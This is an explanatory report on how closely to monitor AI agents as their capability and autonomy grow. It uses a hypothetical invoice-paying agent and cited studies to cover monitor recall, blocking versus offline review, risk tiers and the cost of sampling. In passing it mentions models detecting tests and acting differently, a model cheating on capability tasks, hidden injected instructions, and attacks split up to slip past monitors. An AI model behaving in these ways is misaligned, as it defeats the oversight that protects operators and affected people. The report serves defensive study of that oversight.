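# How Closely to Monitor AI Agents as Their Capability and Autonomy Grow

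## What it means to monitor an AI agent more or less closely

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. It reads the result of each step before choosing the next and can continue for minutes or hours, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Each use of a tool, such as opening a file, running a command or ordering a bank transfer, is a tool call. An agent affects things outside itself only through tool calls.

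Monitoring an agent means observing its activity, either during use or afterwards from records, to detect harmful behaviour and respond to it. Some writers use the word more broadly. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count almost any measurement of a working AI system as monitoring, including its speed and downtime. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and found no settled view on who should monitor, what they should monitor, how often, or how to combine automated and human checks.

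### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, whether or not anyone permits it to. Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving each step. The two often rise together, but Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent that does sums unsupervised all day has a lot. Their scale ranks autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

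Usage data fit that view. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. Most stretches lasted under a minute, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases. Users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably explain part of it. A business's agent can therefore become riskier even if nobody changes the model.

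### Monitoring, testing and permission limits

A hypothetical wholesaler uses an agent to pay 200 supplier invoices a day. The agent opens each invoice that arrives by email, matches it to a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account in a register and orders the transfer.

Before switching the agent on, the wholesaler can test it on a few hundred sample invoices, some of them forged, and count the errors. This shows how the agent handles those invoices in a test. Rao and colleagues list reasons why the result may not carry over: real use is more varied than any test, the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs, and some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may act differently in use.

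The wholesaler can also limit what the agent is able to do, for example by having the bank refuse any transfer from the agent above €20,000. This limit works when nobody is watching, but it doesn't stop a transfer of €18,400 to the wrong account. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, write that limits assume someone has predicted the failure, while monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that limits suffice without human oversight only where engineers have formally described every situation in which the limits must hold. Engineers can do that for a fuel injector, but not for an agent that reads whatever arrives by email.

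Limiting what an agent can do is sometimes better than monitoring it. If the agent could not edit the supplier register, one class of wrong payments would disappear, and this would cost less than any monitor. But someone has to reconfigure the limits each time the agent gets a new job.

### The settings that make up monitoring intensity

"More" and "less" monitoring cover seven separate choices, and their combined setting is the monitoring intensity. The wholesaler might choose either of these arrangements:

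| Setting | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One payment in 20, at random | Every step, including emails and register changes |
| Depth | Actions only | Actions and chain of thought |
| Timing | Offline, on Fridays | Blocking, before any transfer or register change |
| Strength of monitor | Fixed rules on amounts and duplicate invoices | A small AI model on everything, a strong one on whatever it flags |
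| Human review | A clerk skims the week's flags | A clerk decides on each held payment and samples unflagged ones |
| Record retention | 30 days | Two years |
| Speed of response | The following week | Payment held at once, bank access suspended within minutes |

Coverage is the share of the agent's activity that a monitor reads. Low coverage can be sensible. Srikumar and Nguyen note that network security teams learned to log perhaps one data packet in a thousand. Developers can also select what to monitor by risk rather than at random. The automated check in Claude Code skips file reads and edits inside the user's own project, which version control makes easy to review, and examines commands that reach beyond it. It matters which actions the monitor skips. A monitor that read every payment by the wholesaler's agent but none of its register changes would have high coverage and still miss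 the step where the trouble starts.

Depth concerns the kind of material the monitor gets. It may read actions alone, or also the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Reasoning can reveal a bad plan while every action still looks harmless, but it can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company withholds the agent's own prose from its automated check because a statement such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" may lead the check to a wrong decision. The company also withholds the results of tool calls, because web pages and files can contain hidden hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding both kinds of text made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But without this text, the check cannot tell where the agent found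 a number it uses, which may be what matters most in a payment system.

Monitoring can be offline, which means reviewing records after the agent has acted, or blocking, which means reviewing an action before it takes effect, with the power to stop it. Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treated real-time monitoring and activity logs as distinct measures. Manheim and Homewood draw a similar line between control, which prevents failures before or during operation, and oversight, which mostly finds them afterwards. Offline review cannot prevent a failure once the action is irreversible. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes, a checkpoint after that moment "can only document the result". Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions. That is slightly too strict,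 since banks sometimes catch a fraud in time to reverse the transfer, but offline review of payments must happen while reversal is still possible. Blocking avoids this deadline but delays good payments along with bad ones.

### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe how good a monitor is at its job. Recall is the share of harmful actions, among those the monitor reads, that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. If the monitor reads a random sample, the chance of catching any one harmful action is

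chance of a flag = coverage × recall.

Suppose the wholesaler's fixed rules have a recall of 50%. If the light arrangement checks one payment in 20, it flags 2.5% of bad payments. The heavy one, with full coverage and a recall of 90%, flags 90%. Suppose also that one payment in 2,000 is bad and that the heavy monitor's false-alarm rate is 1%. Over ten working days, it will raise an average of about 20 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so the clerk will find something wrong in roughly one flagged payment out of 23. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, most flagged payments are harmless because nearly all payments are harmless.

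Reducing false alarms tends to increase misses, and vice versa. Anthropic's two-stage check for Claude Code shows this tradeoff. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first has flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a recall of 83%. The 17% is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The same check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. Recall is always measured on a particular kind of harm, and a monitor that is excellent at catching theft may be poor at catching honest mistakes.

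A stronger monitor is usually a larger model that reasons for longer, so it costs more to run. Monitoring in stages reduces this cost. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of another set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on the small share that looked risky.

### People, records and response

An automated check can be a stricter form of monitoring than a human reviewer. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one routine approval request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same ones. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session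 to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not guarding their own code, so careful staff on a live system might do a good deal better. But ordinary users approve 97% of such requests, while they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

This is a reason to send people few cases and give them real power over each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says a reviewer should be able to reject the work, demand evidence, narrow the task or let it resume; naming a reviewer without those powers "assigns accountability without control". It also recommends that people review a sample of the cases the monitor did not flag. Without that sample, nobody can estimate recall, because the monitor raises no alarm for the cases it misses.

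Record retention determines whether anyone can reconstruct an event later. Full records of model calls, reasoning steps and tool calls are expensive to store and process, and they may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share. Speed of response is the time from a flag to an action that limits the damage. If a monitor flags a problem within a second but someone reads the flags only once a week, the response can take up to a week. Organisations tend to neglect speed of response. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

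### A payment to the wrong account

On a Tuesday morning, a fraudster posing as Halden Paper, a genuine supplier, emails the wholesaler a convincing invoice for €18,400 and a note that Halden has changed banks. The agent reads the email at 10:14, replaces Halden's account number in the register at 10:15, and orders the transfer at 10:16.

Under the light arrangement, the log records a payment of €18,400 to Halden Paper against a valid purchase order. There is a 95% chance that no monitor reads the entry. If one does, the payment passes the rules because the amount is ordinary and the invoice number is new. The wholesaler finds out five weeks later, when the real Halden asks for its money. By then the transfer probably can't be reversed, and the records have expired. Nobody can tell whether the agent fell for a forged email, misread a genuine one or followed a clerk's instruction. Nor can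 anyone tell whether it changed other suppliers' accounts in the same week.

Under the heavy arrangement, the small model flags the register change at 10:15 because a new account number has arrived by email with an invoice. The strong model reads the email and the agent's reasoning, which is roughly "new bank details, update the register, then pay". The reasoning contains no malice, but it is useful because it shows where the number came from. The system holds both the change and the payment, and a clerk phones Halden on the number in the old file and cancels the transfer by 10:40. The same clerk will deal with about 20 harmless payments that fortnight, and some honest suppliers will wait for their money. With a recall of 90%, one bad payment in ten will still go out.

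Intermediate arrangements may offer a better tradeoff. For example, a strong monitor that read the whole day's records every evening would delay no payments, and it would probably flag the Halden transfer that night, when the bank might still be able to reverse it.

### Who is in a position to watch

The developer that trained the model, the business that deploys the agent and the user who gives it a task could each do some of this monitoring, but they can see different things. Anthropic can observe the tool calls that customers' agents make through its models, but it has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. It often cannot tell whether a financial trade is real or simulated, or whether a person checks the result later. In the Halden case, a developer would see the transfer order but could not tell whose account it named. A developer that has published a model's weights,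 so that others can run it on their own machines, generally cannot see what those users' agents do. A developer can record everything in internal deployment, where it uses its own models for its own work and so is also the deployer.

The wholesaler has the register, the purchase orders and the bank statements, so it is best placed to notice a wrong account. It may still lack access to the agent's reasoning, and Srikumar and Nguyen point out that several companies often hold records of the same task without sharing them.

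Users mostly check agents' results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with agents, found that they rarely watched in real time. They gave agents small tasks, glanced at the screen and reviewed the finished work, one of them "more stringently than if it was a person". Anthropic's data suggest that habits change with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and long-standing users in more than 40%, yet the experienced users interrupt it nearly twice as often. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but says that harder tasks could also explain the interruptions. Code is also easier to test than some other work, such as paying invoices, and a clerk who sees only the message "200 invoices paid" learns of the payments too late to interrupt them.

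The wholesaler has to decide how much monitoring its payments warrant, since every arrangement in the table takes money or time, or reduces privacy. After a year without a bad payment, its finance director will ask whether the clerk can stop telephoning suppliers, and will need to know what evidence would justify less monitoring. A year with no bad payments detected under the light arrangement would be very weak evidence, because that arrangement misses nearly everything. If the bank, an auditor or Halden Paper is told that a strong monitor checks every payment before it leaves, they will want a way to verify that.

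## Which properties of an agent should set the level of monitoring

The wholesaler could decide how closely to watch its payment agent based on how capable the model is, how much autonomy the agent has, which tools and data it can reach, whether its actions are reversible, how bad the worst outcome would be, how many copies are running, or whether the model has misbehaved before. Any of these, used alone, sometimes gives the wrong answer. They also affect different monitoring settings. For example, irreversible actions are a reason to use monitoring that can block an action before it happens, while a more capable model is mainly a reason to use a stronger monitor, since a weak one may not be able to interpret what it reads.

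### Capability

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes for leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

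*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that long. METR added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra now completes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

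The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule that tightened monitoring at every doubling would therefore treat unequal gains as equal.

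Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with task lengths measured inside OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's own update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

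This is less reassuring for monitoring than it sounds, because models do best where success is easy to check, and some harmful tasks are easy to check. Stealing a password is one example, since trying the password shows whether it works.

Capability alone is a poor guide to how closely an agent should be monitored, because what the agent is used for also matters. The strongest model on the market needs little monitoring if it answers staff questions about holiday rules and has no tools, while a much weaker model with access to the company's bank account needs more. Developers' safety policies still rely on capability thresholds, partly because a developer can test a model before release but cannot predict every way customers will use it.

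### Autonomy

Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The best-known descendant is SAE J3016, the car industry's scale of driving automation, which describes what is left for the driver to do. At level 2 the driver must watch the road throughout, at level 3 the driver must take over when the car signals, and at level 4 the car does not need the driver to take over within set conditions.

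The five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* follow the same approach:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request | A clerk pays invoices and asks the agent to find purchase orders |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The clerk pays foreign suppliers and the agent pays the rest |
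| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent plans the payments and asks about disputed invoices |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off chosen actions and resolves blockages | The agent asks only about payments above €5,000 |
| 5 | Observer | Reads logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent pays everything |

Levels from different scales do not match, so a contract or policy that mentions "a level 3 agent" has to name the scale. In the table, "consultant" is level 3 and refers to the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one where "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI.

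*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes measuring autonomy with an assisted evaluation. The tester first runs the agent without help. If the agent fails too often, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then shared work, until the success rate reaches a chosen threshold. The least help needed to reach that threshold determines the agent's autonomy level. This level shows how much autonomy the agent could handle, which may differ from how much its users allow.

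The detailed figures on actual use come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code. The longest stretches of unattended work grew to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, at nearly five hours of human working time. That is a different quantity from agent running time, but Anthropic concludes from the two together that models can handle more autonomy than users give them.

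The study also found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so people are less involved in the work that is harder to check afterwards.

Autonomy alone can overstate or understate an agent's risk. Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar tool calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Routine checks of whether computer systems were running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Neighbouring autonomy levels can also differ little in risk. If a level 4 agent needs only one click from the user to make a payment, and the user always clicks, it is about as risky as a level 5 agent.

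### Access, reversibility and severity

A business can measure an agent's access by listing its tools and weighting each by what it can do. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for banks, assigns a weight of 0.5 to tools that read internal data, 1 to tools that read external data, 2.5 to tools that make reversible changes, and 5 to tools that make irreversible changes. Counting tools can be very misleading. One agent in the paper's simulated bank has 60 tools that only read internal records, while an agent whose single tool is a command line may be able to do nearly anything the computer can do.

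Reversibility matters because it determines whether offline monitoring can still prevent a loss. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, but a reversible action can have irreversible consequences. The wholesaler can undo a change to its supplier register in seconds, yet one such change sent Halden Paper's money to a fraudster. Some irreversible actions, such as emailing a meeting reminder, hardly ever matter.

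Severity is how much harm a wrong action could do. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner rate it from 1 to 10 and the chief risk officer countersign. The rating depends on how people use the agent's output, and that use can change. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, describe credit-scoring tools that lenders had classified as decision support. Reviewers deferred to the scores more and more, until the tools were in effect making the decisions. Severity also leaves out frequency. If the payment agent overpaid every invoice by €3, no single error would look serious, but at 200 invoices a day the wholesaler would lose about €150,000 a year.

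### Copies and past misbehaviour

Copies of an agent are easy to count when one business runs them all. Their number matters because copies share weaknesses, so a forged email that fools one will probably fool the rest. But a thousand copies of an agent that searches a public catalogue need less monitoring than one agent that moves money.

Some harms are visible only across many decisions. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives an example from lending. Several agents estimate how creditworthy each applicant is, then subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Each agent treats applicants with equal scores equally, so every decision passes the agent's own fairness check. But estimates for applicants with short credit histories are more uncertain, so these applicants get lower scores and fewer loans than equally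 creditworthy applicants with long histories. Reading each decision more carefully would not reveal this, so someone has to compare approval rates across groups. The same harm would occur if one agent made all the decisions, so the number of decisions matters as well as the number of agents.

Tests and incident records measure a model's tendency to misbehave. A bad record is a good reason for more monitoring, and misbehavior can also make other measurements unreliable. METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success.

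A clean record is weaker evidence than recorded incidents, because an agent may also have a clean record if it was lightly monitored or recognised that it was being tested. A company that set monitoring by recorded incidents alone would do the least monitoring where its existing monitors missed the most incidents.

### A worked risk score

Narayanan and Nagaraj combine several properties into one score:

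R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T is the sum of the tool weights, capped at 20. The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more go into the top tier, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 into the middle tier, and the rest into the lowest.

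The wholesaler's agent reads emails (1) and purchase orders (0.5), edits the register (2.5) and orders transfers (5), so T is 9. Suppose its impact is 7. Under the light arrangement, where a clerk sees only flagged payments, A is 4 and R is 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 9 = 20.4, which is in the middle tier. If the clerk approved every action, A would be 1 and R would fall to 7.8, in the lowest tier.

If a person approves each action, an agent has an autonomy of 1 and stays in the lowest tier, whatever damage it could do. Even with the maximum impact and tool scores, its total is only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. Before launch, a lowest-tier agent needs only a check on the overall pattern of its outputs, whereas testers deliberately attack a top-tier agent. After launch, software checks whether anyone has changed a lowest-tier agent's instructions once a week instead of at every run, and reviewers have 14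 days instead of two to resolve a warning about its reasoning.

This would be reasonable if the approver were reliable, because someone who examines every action and can refuse it is already a blocking monitor with full coverage, and a second monitor might add little. But the professional testers who approved Claude Code's commands let most of the dangerous ones through. The wholesaler's clerk would do no better on the Halden payment if the approval screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount, since both were correct. An agent that could cause the worst harm on the scale should not be in the lowest tier until someone has tested how many bad actions its approver catches.

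The definitions of impact and autonomy also overlap. Narayanan and Nagaraj's example of impact 10 is an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation". On a strict reading, no agent can have an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 1. A scorer would count human approval twice, first by lowering the impact because a person confirms each action, then by multiplying it by a low autonomy for the same reason. It would be better to rate impact as if nobody approved the agent's actions, then reduce the score only as far as tests of the approver justify.

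The cap on tools only partly works. It keeps the agent with 60 read-only tools in the lowest tier, with a score of 9.2. Adding the agent's raw tool weights to impact times autonomy would instead give 32 and rank it beside agents that execute trades. But 40 read-only tools still get the same tool score as four tools for irreversible actions.

ARC, by contrast, puts the supervised payment agent in its top tier. It rates agents as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and memory, and a single high rating puts an agent in the top tier. Full authority to execute transactions counts as a high rating, even if a clerk approves every transfer. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging could not hide a serious risk. But the top tier fills up, because long-term memory alone is enough to put an agent there. If one agent in ten rated high on each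 dimension, independently of the others, 72% of agents would be in the top tier, and the tier would be little help in deciding which to watch first.

Neither score includes the model's capability or its record of misbehaviour. Replacing the wholesaler's model with a far stronger one would leave R at 20.4, although Narayanan and Nagaraj require new tests whenever the underlying model changes. There is also no evidence yet that either set of tiers predicts real incidents. Narayanan and Nagaraj tried theirs on 17 simulated agents and chose the cap of 20 for that simulation. For now, such scores are much more useful for making people state their assumptions than for measuring risk.

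### Fixed tiers or continuous measures

Both schemes sort agents into tiers, as the EU does with its risk classes. Tiers are clear and enforceable because businesses and engineers know in advance what they must do, and an auditor can check whether an agent in the top tier has the required controls. A sliding scale gives a business more room to argue that its agent needs slightly less monitoring.

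The drawback of this clarity is that small differences can have large effects. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's inventory, an agent that appraises collateral scores 15.8, which puts it in the middle tier. Removing one tool that makes reversible changes would lower its score to 14.8 and move it to the lowest tier. The risk would barely change, but the owner, who also proposes the impact rating, would have much less to do.

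Engin and Hand object more broadly that fixed categories suit only systems that stay the same. One model can summarise articles and support medical decisions on the same day. Defenders of tiers can answer that the business should classify each use instead of the model, and ARC calls for users to reassess an agent whenever its abilities, tools or setting change. That answer does not cover gradual changes in people's behaviour. If a clerk stops reading payments before approving them, the agent gains autonomy in practice, but no reassessment follows because nothing technical has changed.

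Engin and Hand would instead track three things continuously: who really makes the decisions, how far the system runs without people, and who is accountable for the results. A hospital, for instance, could record how often doctors override a diagnostic agent. A falling rate may mean that the agent is now making the decisions or that it has improved, so the hospital would still have to check some of the accepted diagnoses to tell which.

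Engin and Hand concede that nobody has a standard way to measure their three quantities, and that rules that shift too often leave businesses unsure what to do. Continuous measures also need cut-offs before anyone can act on them, just as doctors use a body mass index of 25 to define overweight. Engin and Hand therefore propose a hybrid, in which tiers set the minimum and continuous tracking adjusts oversight within each tier. This seems the best option, provided that it is easier to tighten monitoring than to loosen it. A worrying trend could tighten monitoring at once, while any reduction below the tier's minimum would need a formal reclassification.

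### Rating the agent or rating each action

A tier for the whole agent helps with decisions people must make before the agent starts, such as how long to keep records and who can suspend its bank access. The tier does not show which of the day's thousands of steps need a close look. Even a dangerous agent spends most of its time on harmless steps, so checking every step as closely as the agent's worst action wastes money and produces false alarms.

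Rating each action avoids this waste. Anthropic rated 998,481 tool calls this way for research and found that 0.8% were irreversible. A resource-intensive check limited to those calls would run rarely, but it would miss the change to Halden's account number, which was reversible. Anthropic notes that rating actions in isolation cannot show how they combine over time.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of actions that are individually acceptable but harmful together. An attacker gets an agent to restart a service by hiding an instruction in a log file. The agent has permission to do this, and one restart is harmless, but repeated restarts make the service unusable.

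Their system therefore tracks totals over a whole task. It records how many tool calls past harmless runs of similar tasks made, how many of those calls changed something, and how much text the model processed. It then limits each total to a level that 95% of those runs stayed within. When an agent exceeds a limit, the system holds the next action and prompts the agent to reconsider. It blocks outright any action that breaks a condition in the user's request, such as a named recipient. On the hardest of four sets of tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agents completed at least as many of their proper tasks as before.

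The limits are fairly soft because the system raises them by half after each pause, so an agent that continues through three pauses can reach more than three times the original limit. Totals also miss harm that takes only a few steps. The Halden fraud needed one edit and one transfer, which is normal activity for a payment agent, and the clerk's instruction to pay the day's invoices did not name an account. The connection between steps revealed the fraud, because the account number in the transfer came from an email. A monitor that checks an irreversible action therefore needs to read the earlier steps that supplied its details, even if each of those steps had a low rating.

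## How much monitoring a given risk warrants

A risk rating can show the wholesaler that its payment agent needs closer monitoring than a chatbot that answers questions about holiday rules, but not whether to review 1% of the agent's work or all of it. That depends on how often a fault recurs, how much each failure costs, and how much review costs. The unit below is the session, meaning one run of an agent on one task, including all its steps.

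### The chance of catching a harmful session

Let s be coverage and d be recall, both counted in sessions. If the company picks sessions at random, the monitor catches any one harmful session with probability sd and misses it with probability 1 − sd. It misses all of k harmful sessions with probability (1 − sd)^k, so

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − sd)^k.

With a recall of 0.8, the formula gives:

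| Harmful sessions (k) | Coverage 0.2% | Coverage 5% | Coverage 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 4% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 34% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 15% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Sampling is useful for finding recurring faults, but not for catching a one-off disaster. Reviewing 0.2% of sessions will probably reveal a fault that recurs in 1,000 sessions, but will almost certainly miss a single session in which an agent empties the bank account.

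An agent that repeats a harmful action still does damage before anyone notices. The first catch comes on average at the 625th harmful session (1 divided by 0.0016). By then the company has lost under €2,000 if each session overpays a supplier by €3, but €11.5 million if each sends €18,400 to a fraudster.

The formula also requires each miss to be independent of the others, which is optimistic. A monitor with a recall of 0.8 could catch four in five instances of every fault, or it could always catch four kinds of fault and never a fifth, which could then recur forever without an alarm. Real flags do cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested alarms for agents that leak information. A monitor set to flag 5% of calls flagged something in 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent.

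### When reading a session is worth the cost

For harm that happens once, the calculation starts from expected loss. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk this way, as the loss from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Monitoring averts only part of that loss, so a company should read a session if

p × L × d × r > c.

Here p is the probability that the session is harmful, L is the loss if it is, d is recall, r is the share of the loss that detection averts, and c is the cost of reading the session, including handling false alarms and any loss of privacy.

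The term r is easy to forget, but a monitor with a high d can still have a low r. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on attacks against agents, using about 6,200 transcripts. They counted a flag as well timed only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 71 is too late. The best monitors were very good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, but all the monitors were poor at flagging at the right time when the attacker had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests.

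Suppose, as before, that one of the wholesaler's payments in 2,000 is bad. Suppose also that a bad payment loses €6,000 on average, and that a blocking AI monitor has a recall of 90% and averts 90% of the loss when it catches one. Reading a payment then averts

0.0005 × €6,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 = €2.43.

If the monitor costs 5 cents a payment to run, and 1% of payments trigger a false alarm that takes ten minutes of a clerk's time (€5), c is 10 cents. The wholesaler should have the monitor read every payment. Reviewing the records each evening instead might cut r to 0.5, which would still avert €1.35 a payment. Blocking is better unless the delays it causes cost more than the €1.08 difference.

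The answer changes if the clerk does the reading. Suppose the clerk can catch every bad payment by calling the supplier, at €5 a call. Calling about every payment isn't worthwhile, because each call would avert an average loss of only €2.70, but it is worth calling when the possible loss exceeds about €11,100. If the AI monitor has already cleared a payment, the chance that it is bad drops to about one in 20,000, and the threshold rises to about €110,000. If the monitor has flagged the payment, the chance is about one in 23, and a call averts an average loss of €233.

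The wholesaler can decide without knowing p exactly. The monitor breaks even when p equals c ÷ (L × d × r), which here is about one in 49,000. If bad payments are plausibly more common than that, the monitor pays for itself.

This method helps much less with catastrophes that have never happened, because a company with a few years of records can't tell a probability of one in 100 million from one in a million. Suppose a session costs €2 to read, the possible loss is €50 million, and the monitor would avert 40% of it on average. Reading the session then averts an expected loss of only 20 cents at the lower probability, which isn't worth the cost, but €20 at the higher one, which is ten times the cost.

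Expected loss also understates the case for monitoring if a single failure could bankrupt the company, or if other people bear the loss. A company that counts only its own losses will monitor too little. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets rather than the risk of each deployment.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) builds this kind of pricing into the agent's software. The system sets a cautious price on each risky action, relative to a safe alternative such as drafting a payment for human approval. It carries out the action only if the price fits within what remains of a fixed risk budget. In a test on a live database, the system prevented losses from three different models when the budget was low, partly because a low budget blocks most risky actions, including useful ones.

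### Reasons to read only some sessions

The cost rule gives an all-or-nothing answer for each kind of session. If there are N sessions of one kind and the company reads a share s of them, its net gain is

N × s × (p × L × d × r − c).

The part in brackets is the same whatever the coverage, so each additional session the company reads adds the same gain or loss. The company should therefore read every session if that part is positive and none if it is negative. Reading one payment in 20 is never the best choice under this rule, so it needs some other justification.

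When a fault recurs, catching it once lets the company fix it, which prevents harm in sessions nobody read. The first few sessions read are therefore worth far more than later ones. For the fault that recurs 1,000 times, raising the share of sessions read from zero to 0.2% adds 80 percentage points to the chance of catching it. The next 0.2% adds 16 points, and the 0.2% after that adds 3.

Another purpose of monitoring is to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes. If 20 sessions in a random sample of 1,000 contain a mistake, the true rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. The estimate is about equally precise whether the agent ran 100,000 sessions or 10 million, so reviewing a tiny fraction of a busy agent's sessions is enough.

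Random checks of unflagged work can also compensate for a weak monitor. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, instead of the 80% first assumed, 17 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25.

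Sampling can deter people from misusing an agent if they know about the checks. Under the wholesaler's light arrangement, a clerk who has the agent pay a relative €500 faces a 2.5% chance of being caught. If getting caught means losing a job worth €40,000 a year, the expected penalty is €1,000. It's much less clear that sampling would deter the agent itself, which has no salary to lose.

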